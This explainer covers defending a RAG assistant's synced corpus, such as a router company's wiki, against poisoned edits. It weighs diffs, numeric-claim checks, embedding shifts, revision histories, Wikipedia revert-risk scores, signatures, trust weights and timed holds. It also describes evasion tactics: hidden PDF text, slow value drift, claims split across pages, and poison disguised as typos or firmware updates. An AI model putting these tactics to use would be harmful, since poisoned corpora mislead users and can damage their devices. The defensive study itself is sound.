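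An attacker can also hide whole sentences. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, lists text in the background colour, tiny or transparent text, and text placed outside the page. Text extraction usually keeps these sentences, so a reviewer can see them in the diff even though they are hidden on the page.

Software can label such text as hidden by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that a detector for PDF files needs both, because one that reads only the embedded text may miss an attack in the image, and one that reads only the image may miss text hidden in the file.

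Extraction can lose visible text too. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a Word manual whose pressure limit is stored outside the main body, with the headers, footers and footnotes. A tool that reads only the body drops the limit, and the model then summarises the manual without it. If someone moved a safety warning from the body to the footer, the diff would list it as removed even though it was still on the page. A reviewer who checked only the page might dismiss this as an error in the diff.

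### Why a changed hash is weak evidence of an attack

A hash shows that content has changed, but not why. Even images often change. For one dataset of 3.3 million images, Carlini and colleagues compared the files downloaded in 2018 with the files at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Their proposed hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available.

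Most of these mismatches were presumably harmless, since re-encoding or resizing an image changes its hash. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would reject fewer images. But Carlini and colleagues do not recommend it as a defence, because an attacker can alter a malicious image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

For a wiki, the operator has to judge what each edit does to the content.

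### Comparing numbers, names, links and instructions

Software can extract from the old and new text the details that users act on, and compare them. The reviewer then sees a change such as "10 seconds → 30 seconds" instead of two long paragraphs.

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, tested a similar method on dollar amounts and percentages in US tax guidance. The software uses text patterns to turn a sentence into a record with a subject, a qualifier, a value and a unit, such as (standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars). It then checks whether other passages give the same value for the same subject. The corpus consisted of 2,742 passages from five Internal Revenue Service publications. Patil made 430 false versions of passages by raising amounts by $1 to $1,000 or lowering them by about 3%. The software detected all 430, while a comparison of embeddings detected only 79.

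The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Patil altered only amounts that the software had already extracted and found in at least two places. This was true of 86 of the 199 distinct claims. The method has nothing to compare when a value appears only once, such as the reset time of an older router with a single wiki page. In those cases, a diff provides the value from the previous version for comparison.

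Patil also reports no false alarms, but measured this on 100 Wikipedia passages in which the software found no government amounts to check. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the software would flag a legitimate update.

In another test, Patil tried to get altered amounts past the software, and 43 of 139 attempts succeeded. In all 43, Patil had written the amount in words, shortened it to a form like "$15.5K", or expressed it as a percentage of last year's figure, and the software failed to extract the value. No attempt using look-alike digits succeeded.

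The comparison has only been proposed for names, links and instructions, which the tests did not cover. Links should be the easiest to check, since software can list every web address in a new passage and flag any domain that the page did not link to before. Instructions are harder to check because adding the word "not" can reverse a step.

A changed number can also be an honest correction. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that tests RAG systems on faulty documents, includes numeric typos and outdated values because they are common in working knowledge bases. A volunteer who corrects "100 seconds" to "10 seconds" produces the same kind of diff entry as an attacker who changes 10 to 30. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that attackers can disguise poison as plausible typos, so a reviewer can't assume that an apparent typo is harmless.

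### Comparing embeddings

An operator could also measure how far an edit moves a passage's embedding:

Δ = 1 − cos(e_old, e_new).

The result is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Prajapati suggests using embeddings to detect changes in meaning, but only as future work. Thornton surveyed a related measure, the distance between a document's embedding and the average embedding of the corpus, and calls the results exploratory.

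In Patil's measurements, embedding similarity rarely revealed small edits. Across 174 pairs of passages that differed in a value, the average cosine similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. A threshold of Δ = 0.05 detected none of the changes, and a threshold of 0.02 detected one with the first model and three with the second. Larger changes in value were no easier to detect, and a change of $50,000 left the similarity at 0.9998.

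Patil also presents a proof that embeddings must miss such changes, but the measurements are better evidence, because the proof relies on an assumption that fails in modern embedding models. The proof treats an embedding as the average of n token representations. If an edit alters t of them and the others stay the same, the average can move by at most (t/n) · B, where B is the largest change in any single representation. In modern embedding models, however, each token's representation depends on the tokens around it, so an edit can also change the representations of tokens it leaves in place.

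A small edit barely changes a page's embedding, which helps the page keep its rank but also hides the edit from this check. Embedding shifts are more promising for detecting wholesale replacement, such as a lapsed antenna site that now sells food supplements, though they would also flag legitimate rewrites.

### Asking the same questions before and after

The most direct comparison is to ask the assistant a fixed set of questions with the old corpus and again with the new one. But a language model often gives different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed.

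Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured this effect with 400 questions from Natural Questions. The assistant retrieved eight documents per question from a large collection of web text, and the collection grew from one part to seven between the two versions. For each question, Ning collected two answers from each version and had another model judge which answers meant the same thing. The measure is

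excess churn = (1 − c̄) − (1 − w̄),

where c̄ is the average agreement between answers from different versions and w̄ the average agreement between two answers from the same version. Answers from different versions disagreed in 21.1% of comparisons, but answers from the same version already disagreed in 10.9%. The growth of the corpus therefore accounts for about 10 percentage points. On 200 questions from another dataset, TriviaQA, the excess was only about 2 points.

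Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points despite these changes, because 46 of 800 paired answers stopped matching the reference answer while 34 started matching it. An operator who watched only the accuracy score would have missed most of the changes.

Suppose the router company keeps its 500 test questions from before launch and asks each one once per night. At the noise level in Ning's main study, about 54 answers would change even if nobody had edited anything. Ning also used a stricter rule that counts a question only if the two old answers agree, the two new answers agree, and every old answer disagrees with every new one. Forty of the 400 questions met this rule. A question about a falsified reset time would also meet it if the assistant answered 10 seconds both times before the sync and 30 seconds both times after.

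Comparing the retrieved passages takes less compute than comparing answers, and the results are less noisy. Each search returned the same documents in the same order every time Ning repeated it. But the operator has to compare the text of the passages as well as their identifiers. If an attacker edits "Factory reset", the list of retrieved pages stays the same, and the operator can detect the new content only from the changed hash.

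Ning recommends a procedure for checking updates before release but did not test it, and studied a growing corpus rather than a poisoned one. How well the procedure would detect poison is therefore unknown. Its main limit is probably coverage. With eight passages per question, 500 questions can retrieve at most 4,000 of the router company's 250,000 passages, or 1.6%. An attacker who targets a question outside the set would go unnoticed. The company could have a language model write new questions about each changed passage, but this is also untested.

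### How many alarms a reviewer would get

All these comparisons produce false alarms, and the number matters more than it may seem, because almost every edit is harmless. Suppose that 1,000 wiki pages change before a nightly sync and one of the edits is malicious. A detector has 90% recall, which means that it catches nine out of ten malicious edits, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The expected numbers are

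true alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms: 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50.

Only about one alarm in 57 is real. At three minutes each, the alarms would take an employee two and a half hours a night. Most nights would probably have no malicious edit. If there were one every 100 nights, the employee would read about 5,000 false alarms in that time and an average of 0.9 true ones, and would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking.

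| Harmless edits wrongly flagged | False alarms per night | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |

Improving recall from 90% to 100% would add only 0.1 true alarms, so reducing false alarms does far more for the reviewer.

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) tested a filter that removes documents with unusually high perplexity from a corpus of about two million. In an extreme case, to remove 20 of the 40 poisoned documents, the filter also had to remove about 512,000 harmless ones, or 25,600 for every poisoned document removed.

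Besides improving the detector, the operator can have it examine fewer edits, starting with the changed passages that come up for the most questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ranks documents this way to find hubs, items that appear in the results for many unrelated questions. The software runs thousands of sample searches, counts how often each item appears near the top, and combines that count with other signals, such as whether the searches concern different subjects.

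In two collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-ranked items included nine of the hubs and the top 20 included them all. But these hubs were embeddings optimised to match as many searches as possible, whereas a false reset time would mostly come up for questions about resets. When the researchers planted ten hubs aimed at particular subjects alongside 15 harmless popular items, the popular items filled all ten places for review. Restricting the searches to the targeted subject recovered every planted hub.

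For the router company, the ranking would be more useful for deciding which changed pages to check first than for detecting poison. The company could run the previous day's 3,000 questions against the new index and count how often each changed passage reaches the top eight. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 changed pages appear at all. Running the same detector on just those pages would raise about five false alarms instead of 50, and it would still have a 90% chance of catching the malicious edit if the edit is on one of them. It probably is, since an attacker has little reason to edit a page that users' questions don't retrieve.

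However, one day's questions will miss rare but serious ones. A page about recovering from a failed firmware update should always get a review, because a wrong step could ruin the router. Habler and colleagues leave checking new items during indexing to future work, and they did not test their ranking on edits to existing pages, so the saving in the router example is calculated rather than measured.

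### What a diff can miss

A diff can't reveal poison that was already in the first copy. If someone changed the reset time before the router company's first sync, the false 30 seconds becomes the baseline, and the volunteer's correction to 10 triggers the alarm. Comparing passages with each other helps only if enough of them are correct. In a small test of Patil's software with three sources, the detection rate was 83% when one source was poisoned and 46% when all three were. For its own products, the router company can do better by checking the first copy against its manuals, starting with the pages the assistant uses most.

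Slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose the company flags any number that changes by more than 50% in one sync. An attacker could raise the reset time from 10 to 13, then to 17, 22 and 30 seconds over four syncs. The largest step is 36%, so none of them triggers an alarm, but the final value is three times the original. If d measures the difference between two versions and τ is the alarm threshold, then

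d(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) < τ at every sync t, while d(xₜ, x₀) > τ in the end.

The remedy is to compare each new version with an older, approved baseline x₀ as well as with the previous night's copy. LiveVectorLake makes this practical because it records when each paragraph was current and can reconstruct the corpus for any past date. Patil proposes periodically rechecking values against authoritative sources to catch gradual changes, but leaves this as future work.

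Comparing against an old baseline also gets harder over time, because every legitimate edit adds to the diff. After three months, most of a busy wiki page may differ from the baseline. The operator then has to approve a newer one, and if software does this automatically, the new baseline will include any malicious edits that have accumulated. It is more practical to keep a long-term baseline only for details that should rarely change, such as reset times, default passwords and download addresses.

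An attacker can also spread a false claim over several pages. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on AI agents that store memories between sessions, mentions an attack that combines individually harmless fragments into a harmful set. On the router wiki, one edit could state that "classic" models need 30 seconds, and another could add a new router to the list of classic models. A reviewer who reads each edit alone may accept both. A test question about the new router would reveal the combined effect if the assistant retrieves both passages.

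The last problem is a malicious edit that looks like a routine update. Carlini and colleagues warn that changes can appear valid to human reviewers, and attacks such as CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG present the correct answer as outdated. Suppose an edit reads "Since firmware 4.2, hold the button for 30 seconds instead of 10." The diff lists it, the number comparison flags it, and the test question gets a new answer, but a genuine update would produce the same results. The router company can ask its own engineers whether firmware 4.2 changed the reset time. If the edit concerns an internet provider's settings, there may be nobody at the company who knows, in which case the reviewer has to check who made the edit and what else that person has changed.

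## Checking who changed a source and how

A revision history can help a reviewer judge an edit when the diff alone is not enough. For the sentence "Since firmware 4.2, hold the button for 30 seconds instead of 10", the router company's diff contains the old and new text. The wiki's history also records who added the sentence, when, the editor's comment, and whether anyone had undone the same change before.

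### What a history adds to a diff

A nightly diff compares two copies of a page, so it combines all the edits made between them. Suppose a new account changes a number from 10 to 30 in the afternoon, a volunteer restores 10, and another new account changes it back to 30 at 01:52. The diff shows one change from 10 to 30, but the page's edit history shows all three edits, so the reviewer can see that a volunteer has already rejected the new number. If the volunteer had made the last edit, the diff would be empty and the company would not learn that anyone had tried to falsify the page.

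MediaWiki also lists every edit an account has made, so a reviewer can connect changes on different pages. If one account calls a new router a "classic" model on one page and lists a 30-second reset for "classic" models on another, its list shows both edits. The list also shows when an attacker raises a number slightly each night, unless each change comes from a different account.

### Reviewing one suspicious edit

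Suppose the comparison of numbers flags the "Factory reset" page, and an employee opens its history.

| What the employee checks | What the history contains |
|---|---|
| Account age | Two days |
| Other edits by the account | Two spelling corrections and a new link on "Lost password" |
| Time | 01:52, eight minutes before the sync |
| Edit comment | "fixed typo" |
| Earlier reversals | A volunteer undid the same change nine hours ago |

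The comment doesn't match the edit, which adds a claim about a firmware version. The employee opens the link on "Lost password", which leads to a domain the manufacturer doesn't own. The release notes for firmware 4.2 don't mention the reset button, and an engineer confirms that the time is still 10 seconds. The employee keeps the previous day's passages for both pages and tells the wiki's volunteers.

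Only the release notes and the engineer's answer help show whether the sentence is true. An honest newcomer who registered to correct a mistake and wrote a careless comment could have left the same edit history. The history still helps in deciding which edits to call an engineer about.

The time of the edit is a particularly strong clue. In Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds that an edit is malicious:

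odds after = odds before × (share of malicious edits with the clue / share of harmless edits with the clue).

Suppose again that one edit in 1,000 is malicious. If 60% of malicious edits but only 10% of harmless ones come from accounts less than a week old, a new account multiplies the odds that an edit is malicious by 6. If attackers make half their edits in the last ten minutes before the sync, while harmless edits are spread evenly over the day, an edit made in those ten minutes has its odds multiplied by about 72, because ten minutes is 0.7% of a day. For an edit with both features, the odds rise from 1:999 to 432:999, a probability of about 30%.

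The shares for attackers are invented, and the multiplication assumes the two clues are independent. But if edits arrive evenly, only about seven of 1,000 harmless ones fall in those ten minutes, so an employee could read them all every morning. An attacker could avoid this check by editing earlier, but the volunteers would then have more time to undo the edit.

### How Wikipedia scores edits

Wikipedia's volunteers also have too many edits to read closely. The Wikimedia Foundation provides machine-learning models that estimate an edit's revert risk, the probability that another editor will undo it. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes a model for 47 languages and compares it with ORES, the system Wikipedia used at the time. A simpler model works for all languages. Both models support only Wikipedia's articles, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, so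 a company that syncs another wiki cannot rely on them.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* lists test results for edits made from August 2024 to September 2025. For each wiki, Wikimedia Foundation staff chose the threshold at which the software flagged about 15% of the edits that nobody undid. The percentages below were calculated from the counts they published.

| Wikipedia | Threshold | Share of undone edits that the model flagged | Share of flagged edits that editors undid |
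|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 97% | 23% |
| Norwegian | 0.57 | 92% | 28% |
| German | 0.56 | 80% | 18% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 80% | 1% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 56% | 9% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% | 14% |

The model caught the same share of undone edits on the German and Urdu Wikipedias. But editors on Urdu Wikipedia undid just 0.2% of edits, so only about one in 100 of the edits the model flagged there had been undone. Even on German Wikipedia, more than four in five flagged edits stayed. An operator who rejected every flagged edit would therefore reject mostly good ones. At this setting, the model would wrongly flag 150 of every 1,000 harmless edits.

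The thresholds also differ between languages. An edit scored at 0.72 would be above the German threshold and below the Japanese one, so a company that syncs several languages needs a threshold for each.

For poisoning, the larger problem is that the figures measure how well the model predicts which edits volunteers will undo. If someone inserted a plausible false number and nobody noticed, the test counted the edit as good and a low score for it as a correct prediction. Volunteers also undo edits for reasons unrelated to truth, such as style. Nobody can calculate from these counts how much deliberate, well-written misinformation the model would catch.

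### How Wikipedia gates edits

Some Wikipedias use Automoderator, software that undoes any edit scoring above a threshold set by the wiki's community. At least eight Wikipedias were using it in November 2025, including the Chinese and Spanish ones, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*. In the announcement, the foundation offered six of them the multilingual model, which it expected to undo more bad edits with fewer mistakes. Administrators could set the threshold from 0.85 to 1, and the foundation advised starting at a high value such as 0.99. The foundation planned the switch to the multilingual model for November 2025 but postponed it to 2026.

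Wikimedia Phabricator gives an estimated false positive rate of about 1% for Automoderator at one of its thresholds. Wikimedia Foundation staff proposed approximating this rate by counting how many of a bot's reversals another user then undid. It is therefore a share of reversals rather than of all harmless edits, and isn't comparable with the 15% above. Ukrainian Wikipedia's editors reviewed the simpler model's false positives and switched Automoderator off.

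A high threshold suits software that acts without human review, but it leaves volunteers to catch the less obvious edits, which probably include well-formed sentences with a wrong number.

Wikipedia administrators can protect a page so that only certain accounts can edit it. The "autoconfirmed" level on English Wikipedia usually requires an account that is at least four days old and has at least ten edits, which a patient attacker can easily meet. On pages with pending changes protection, edits by new or unregistered users stay hidden from most readers until a reviewer accepts them. A sync job that requests the latest revision may receive the unreviewed text, so the operator should check that it requests the accepted version. Reviewers mainly look for vandalism and obvious problems, so acceptance doesn't mean someone has verified every number.

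English Wikipedia asks search engines not to list a new article until a volunteer has reviewed it or it is 90 days old, as Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains. An operator can apply the same rule to keep unreviewed new articles out of the corpus. The rule doesn't cover edits to old articles, and it allows unreviewed articles in after 90 days.

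### Signals for organisations that reuse Wikipedia

Wikimedia Enterprise is the foundation's data service for companies that reuse its content. With each article, it supplies details that a company would otherwise have to collect from the history, including the editor's number of edits, the date of their first edit, any special rights they have, the edit comment, the revert-risk score and the page's protection. It also counts tags such as "citation needed". According to Wikimedia Enterprise, its newer models also assess whether text needs references and how risky the existing ones are.

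One sample record describes an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The editor had made 1,632 edits since October 2022, and the comment described the edit as an attempt to simplify a cell in the article's summary box. The page was protected against very new accounts, and 527 users were watching it. The model still gave the edit a revert risk of 0.72 and predicted that someone would undo it. A rule that used only the score would reject the edit, although a reviewer who saw this history would probably accept it after a quick look at the text.

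The record could also mislead in the other direction, since an attacker who took over the same account would inherit its edit count and start date. Wikimedia Enterprise cautions that a single revision, even by the most trusted editor, is not much of a signal, and that trust in a text grows over several revisions. Its *What are Credibility Signals* adds that the feature does not rank edits as good or bad or judge accuracy. The company syncing the content has to decide, for each combination of signals, whether to take an edit or wait for the next revision.

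### Sources without a public history

The operator can only review what the source records, and most websites publish no history at all.

| Source | Who made a change | Steps between two syncs | What the operator should store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wiki | Account name | Every revision | Revision numbers and hashes |
| Code repository | A name, sometimes with a signature | Every recorded version | Identifier of the last version synced |
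| Forum | Account name | Often only a note that the author edited the post | Every copy fetched |
| Ordinary website | Usually only the site's owner | None | Every copy fetched and the domain's registration details |

Code repositories have the most robust histories. In Git, which most software projects use, each version has an identifier computed from its content and the previous version's identifier. If someone alters an old version, every later identifier changes. But anyone can enter any author name in Git, so the operator should rely on signatures or on the hosting site's record of who uploaded the change.

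For an ordinary website, the operator has to build a history by saving each copy the sync job fetches. If 1,000 pages of 8,000 characters changed every night, the copies would take up about 8 megabytes a night, or 3 gigabytes a year. They show what the text was at each fetch, but not who changed it or how often it changed in between. Fetching more often captures more of the intermediate versions.

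Information about the domain can partly replace information about the author. Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes a service with data on more than 70,000 websites, including when each domain was registered and what assessments of its reliability exist. If the retired engineer's antenna site has been online for years but its domain was registered last month, a new owner may have bought the domain after it lapsed. An old registration date doesn't rule out a new owner, because a domain that changes hands before its registration ends may keep its original date.

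Editing histories can also help assess other websites. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, predicted whether a website was reliable from how Wikipedia's editors had used it as a reference. The model scored about 0.80, where 1 is perfect, for English and about 0.65 for languages with mid-sized Wikipedias. One of its best predictors was how long links to a site stayed in articles. That is a reasonable measure of a site's general reputation, but a site can keep that reputation for some time after an attacker takes it over.

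### Signed documents and trust levels

Provenance is evidence of where a document came from and who vouched for it. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists several kinds, including metadata, digital signatures, hashes and the author's institution. A signature provides the strongest link between a text and a publisher. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, and the check fails if an attacker has changed even one character since.

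A valid signature doesn't prove that the text is true or current. An attacker could resend an old signed manual with a reset time that no longer applies. To prevent this, the publisher can include a version number in the signed text, and the sync job can reject any version older than the one it has.

Signatures work poorly for an open wiki. Volunteers rarely sign their edits, so a corpus that accepts only signed documents would have to exclude the router wiki. The wiki's server could sign every page automatically, but it would also sign pages that vandals had edited. Its signatures would therefore prevent tampering between the wiki and the company, but not on the wiki itself.

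Operators can instead give each source a trust level and use it in the ranking. A simple version multiplies the similarity score by a weight:

S′(Q, Tᵢ) = w(source of Tᵢ) · S(Q, Tᵢ).

Suppose the router company adds its own manuals to the corpus with a weight of 1 and gives wiki pages a weight of 0.8. The falsified "Factory reset" page falls from a similarity score of 0.85 to 0.68, so it now ranks below the correct manual passage, which keeps its score of 0.78.

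The false page may still reach the model. The model receives eight passages, and if only two manual passages deal with resets, wiki pages can fill the rest. Giving wiki pages a much lower weight would push out the false page, but also the volunteers' solutions to problems that the manual doesn't cover. If no manual covers an older router, all the relevant passages have the same weight, so the weighting doesn't change their ranking.

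There is little research on provenance for RAG, and few defence papers address corpus integrity. Xu and colleagues mention *D-RAG*, which spreads provenance and access control over several parties, and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, which uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines provenance weights with checks on new documents and on the model's answer. It recovers the correct answer only when poisoned passages are a minority of the top-k, and its provenance weight depends on an assumption about document labels.

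### What RAGShield's signatures can and cannot stop

RAGShield, whose comparison of amounts appeared in the previous section, began as a defence based on provenance. In the paper's first version, from April 2026, Patil proposed that each document carry a signed statement of its origin. The system would reject documents without a valid statement, sort sources into trust levels, and rank passages partly by trust.

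The first version includes a bound on attack success when nobody can forge a signature. For an outsider without a key, the reasoning comes down to

Pr[attack succeeds] ≤ Pr[attacker forges a signature],

because a malicious document without a valid signature never enters the corpus. With modern signature methods, the right-hand side is close to zero. The bound doesn't apply to anyone who has a valid key or can get a publisher to sign false text.

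Patil tested the system on 500 passages with 63 attack documents and reported an attack success rate of 0% for the full defence. With signatures alone, insiders succeeded in 8–11% of cases, little better than the 8–13% with no defence. Because so few attacks succeeded even without a defence, the 0% is less impressive than it would be against attacks that usually succeed.

To address the insider problem, Patil added cross-source checks, which compare a document's claims with those in other sources. The defence depends on these checks when an insider has a valid signature. But the 0% success rate excludes attacks in which insiders replaced an existing document instead of adding one. Those attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases, a higher rate than undefended attacks reached in the other tests, probably because replacing a document also removes the original text that would have competed with the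 poisoned version.

The 17.5% result is more relevant to a synced wiki, because almost every malicious edit to an existing page is an in-place replacement. Neither number predicts what would happen in a working system, because the first version simulated its signatures and compared RAGShield with simulations of other defences rather than the original software.

To counter replacement, Patil proposed that the system either store the hash of each approved document and reject any replacement that doesn't match, or periodically re-check documents already in the corpus. The hash rule suits a manual better than a wiki, where it would block every legitimate edit until someone approved it.

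### How the later version checks other sources

The later version has a new title, *RAGShield: Detecting Numerical Claim Manipulation in Government RAG Systems*, and concentrates on altered amounts. Signatures are now only the first layer. It also states their limit formally. For an insider A with a valid key,

ASR(A, signatures only) = ASR(A, no defence),

since the insider can change a number and sign the altered document. This version uses real signatures, although the rival defences are still Patil's own reconstructions from published descriptions.

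For each amount in a new passage, the software looks up the same claim in a register and leaves out entries from the passage's own source. It then calculates

κ = (number of other sources that agree) / (number of other sources).

If there are at least two other sources, the claim is "verified" when κ is above 0.8, "suspicious" when κ is 0, and "disputed" in between. With only one other source, any disagreement makes the claim suspicious. The system replaces a suspicious or disputed passage with the most trusted passage that contains the majority's value.

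In the main test, 86 of the 430 attacks imitated in-place replacement by raising an amount by $1, and the software detected all of them. This does not show that Patil has solved the problem behind the 17.5%, because the test used only amounts that appeared at least twice, so no replacement could remove the only correct value from the corpus.

The two versions also measure different things. In the later one, an attack on the tax documents counts as successful if the software doesn't block the altered passage, so the success rate without a defence is 100% by definition. Patil had a language model answer only eight questions. It gave the false amount for all eight without the defence and the correct amount for seven with it. The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

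### Accounts and histories that look trustworthy

Reviewing authors works best when attackers have bad records, but some have good ones. A stolen account keeps its age, edit count and rights, and a stolen signing key produces valid signatures. Patil points to the attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose customers received malicious code through its own signed updates. In a wiki history, the best clue to a stolen account is a change in its habits, such as an editor of antenna articles suddenly changing password instructions at an unusual hour. That clue is weak because honest editors also take up new subjects.

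An attacker without stolen credentials can still correct spelling on the router wiki for six months, gain the volunteers' trust, and then make one false edit. A rule that skips review for accounts older than 90 days would let that edit through. The editor who wrote many false articles on Russian history for Chinese Wikipedia had built up a record over many years, partly from those same articles. It is therefore safer to shorten review for editors with good records than to skip it, at least for changes to passwords, links and steps that could damage a router.

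A source's revision history can also change. On Wikipedia, certain users can hide a revision's text, author or comment if it contains private or harmful material. Wikimedia Enterprise has a separate field showing whether each of these is hidden. If the company syncing the corpus has already copied text that is later hidden, it should fetch the page again and remove the old passage. On a smaller wiki, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could delete a page along with its history and create it anew. In Git, a repository's owner can replace the recorded history with a different one.

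An operator can detect most changes to a source's revision history by storing revision numbers and hashes at each sync. If a version recorded at an earlier sync is missing from the current history, the history has changed since then. This check doesn't identify who changed it or recover versions that the operator never copied.

### Sources that copy one another

Checking a claim against several sources helps only if each source got it independently. Suppose two router blogs copy the reset time from the community wiki, and the company syncs all three. If an attacker changes the time on the wiki to 30 seconds and the blogs copy the change, all three sources will agree on 30 seconds because of one edit.

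Patil's formula for the minimum chance of detection illustrates the problem:

P ≥ r · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ).

Here r is the share of real claims that the software extracts, p is the share of its extractions that are correct, and k is the number of independent sources. With r = 1, p = 0.833 and k = 3, the result is 99.5%. If the three sources contain copies of the same text, an extraction error in one will probably occur in all of them, so the effective k is 1 and the result falls to 83.3%. If the copied text is itself false, the formula no longer applies, because it assumes the sources supply a correct value.

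Patil defines independent sources as ones that publish a value through different channels, such as a tax agency's publication and an official government gazette. The main test did not meet this standard very well, because all five publications came from the same tax agency and two sections that gave the same amount could count as two sources.

Compromised sources can also outvote honest ones. With k equally trusted sources, the method tolerates ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ compromised ones, which is one out of three or two out of five. In the small test with three sources, the software still raised an alarm for 87.5% of claims when two sources were poisoned, but Patil notes that the alarm could then flag the correct value instead of the false one. Trust weights can reduce the number of sources an attacker needs to compromise. If the company gives its manuals a weight of 1 and three other sources 0.3 each,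 the manuals outweigh the rest by 1 to 0.9, so an attacker needs to compromise only the manuals.

An operator can reduce false agreement by grouping sources that share an owner or have nearly identical text, and counting each group once. If two blogs changed their numbers a day after a wiki did, they probably copied the wiki. Saved copies of ordinary web pages help establish the order of edits, because the current copy alone doesn't show which site changed first.

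### When the only source with the news is right

Suppose firmware 4.2 changes the reset time to 30 seconds. The first volunteer to update the wiki is right, and every other source is out of date. Applied strictly, the cross-source check would give the new value a κ of 0, label it suspicious, and serve the old value of 10 seconds instead. It would treat an attacker's false edit the same way, so it can't distinguish a correct first update from an attack.

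The later version of RAGShield checks changes to government figures against a calendar of when they usually happen. US tax amounts, for example, usually change after an announcement in October or November, so the software flags a change in May. In a test with 100 attacks, the calendar alone caught 22. An attacker can consult the same calendar and wait until October, and a genuine emergency change in May would trigger an alarm. The router company could use its firmware release dates similarly.

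Unscheduled news is harder to handle. Wikimedia's breaking-news signal is based on sudden spikes in editing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}* describes the first version as a flag that would apply to new entries for 24 hours. A flag like this shows that a subject is changing quickly, but not which version is correct.

Suppose a wiki editor reports that an internet provider has just changed its connection settings and that routers with the old ones will stop working. Blocking the report leaves customers offline if it is true, but publishing it could disconnect them if it is false. The company can check with the provider through a contact it already has rather than through a link in the new edit. Until the provider answers, the assistant could tell users that the settings may have changed but that the company has not confirmed the new ones.

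## Holding back new content until it has been checked

An operator who isn't sure about an edit can hold it back to give the source's editors time to undo it, or an employee time to check whether it is true. But during the wait, the assistant keeps answering from the old version, and most of the edits it is missing are honest.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two timing defences against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before it is copied. Frontrunning works because the time that false text must stay on the page to get into the copy can be a few minutes. If the operator makes that time longer than editors need to find and undo the edit, the editors remove the text before it can do harm.

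### Copying pages in random order

Wikipedia's old dump process copied articles in numerical order. If it had instead spread the copying over 24 hours and chosen articles at random, an attacker would have had to keep the false text up all day to be sure of success. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would protect

1 − Δ/(tₙ − t₀) = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles, where t₀ and tₙ are the start and end of the copying and 2.5 hours is the average time that editors took to undo a bad edit. Random order can't keep out an edit that stays up for the whole run. The estimate also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the edit back.

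The router company's job needs only minutes to read the changed pages, so shuffling their order would make little difference. The company could instead start the job at a random time each day. An edit that lasts 30 minutes would then have about a 2% chance of getting into the corpus, however well the attacker timed it, compared with almost 100% when the job always starts at 02:00. The attacker would need about 33 attempts on different days to have a 50% chance of success, and the volunteers could block the account after any attempt.

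### Holding a copy while editors work

The other proposal is to hold the copy for a set period and apply any reversals that trusted editors make in that time before releasing it. From their Wikipedia data, Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%. The 90% figure is too high for false text in general, because the data leave out edits that nobody undid.

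Waiting does not by itself remove false content. If the router company copies the wiki on Tuesday and releases the same copy on Wednesday, any false sentences are still in it. The company has to check the page history again before the release and remove any edits that the wiki's editors have since undone.

A system that holds back new content should accept reversals only from trusted editors, such as the wiki's administrators. Otherwise an attacker could use a reversal to remove a genuine correction or a safety warning from the held copy.

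Trusted reversals should also take effect without a hold of their own. Suppose a false edit stays on the wiki for 30 hours and the company holds changes for 24. With nightly syncs and a randomly timed edit, there is a 25% chance that the false text is still on the page when the hold ends. If it gets through, it stays in the corpus for 24 hours when the correction takes effect at the next sync, but for 48 hours when the correction has to wait as well. The expected exposure is 6 hours in one case and 12 in the other, compared with 30 hours with no hold. In general, if s is the time for which the edit survives and H is a hold of one or more whole days, the expected exposure with prompt corrections is

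max(0, s − H).

An attacker who knows the schedule can do better than this average. An edit made at 01:59 has to last only slightly more than 24 hours to pass the hold, and it then stays in the corpus until the next sync.

### Copying only text that has lasted

A related rule doesn't need a held copy. At each sync, the job copies the latest revision from the page's history that stayed on the page for at least a set time, such as 24 hours. This rule relies on the same condition, because it makes d at least 24 hours.

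Suppose the "Factory reset" page has this history:

| Revision | When it was on the page | Reset time |
|---|---|---|
| A | For months, until Tuesday 01:55 | 10 seconds |
| B | Tuesday, 01:55 to 02:25 | 30 seconds |
| C | From Tuesday 02:25 | 10 seconds |

At 02:00 on Tuesday, revision B is five minutes old, so the job copies A. On Wednesday, revision C is 25 minutes short of a day old, so the job copies A again. On Thursday it copies C, and the false number in B never enters the corpus.

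The rule fails if it only counts hours. If B had stayed up for 30 hours before a volunteer undid it, B would still have been the latest revision to have lasted a full day until C had lasted a day too. During that day, the job could have copied the false number even though it had already been corrected. To avoid this, the job should skip any revision that a trusted editor has undone.

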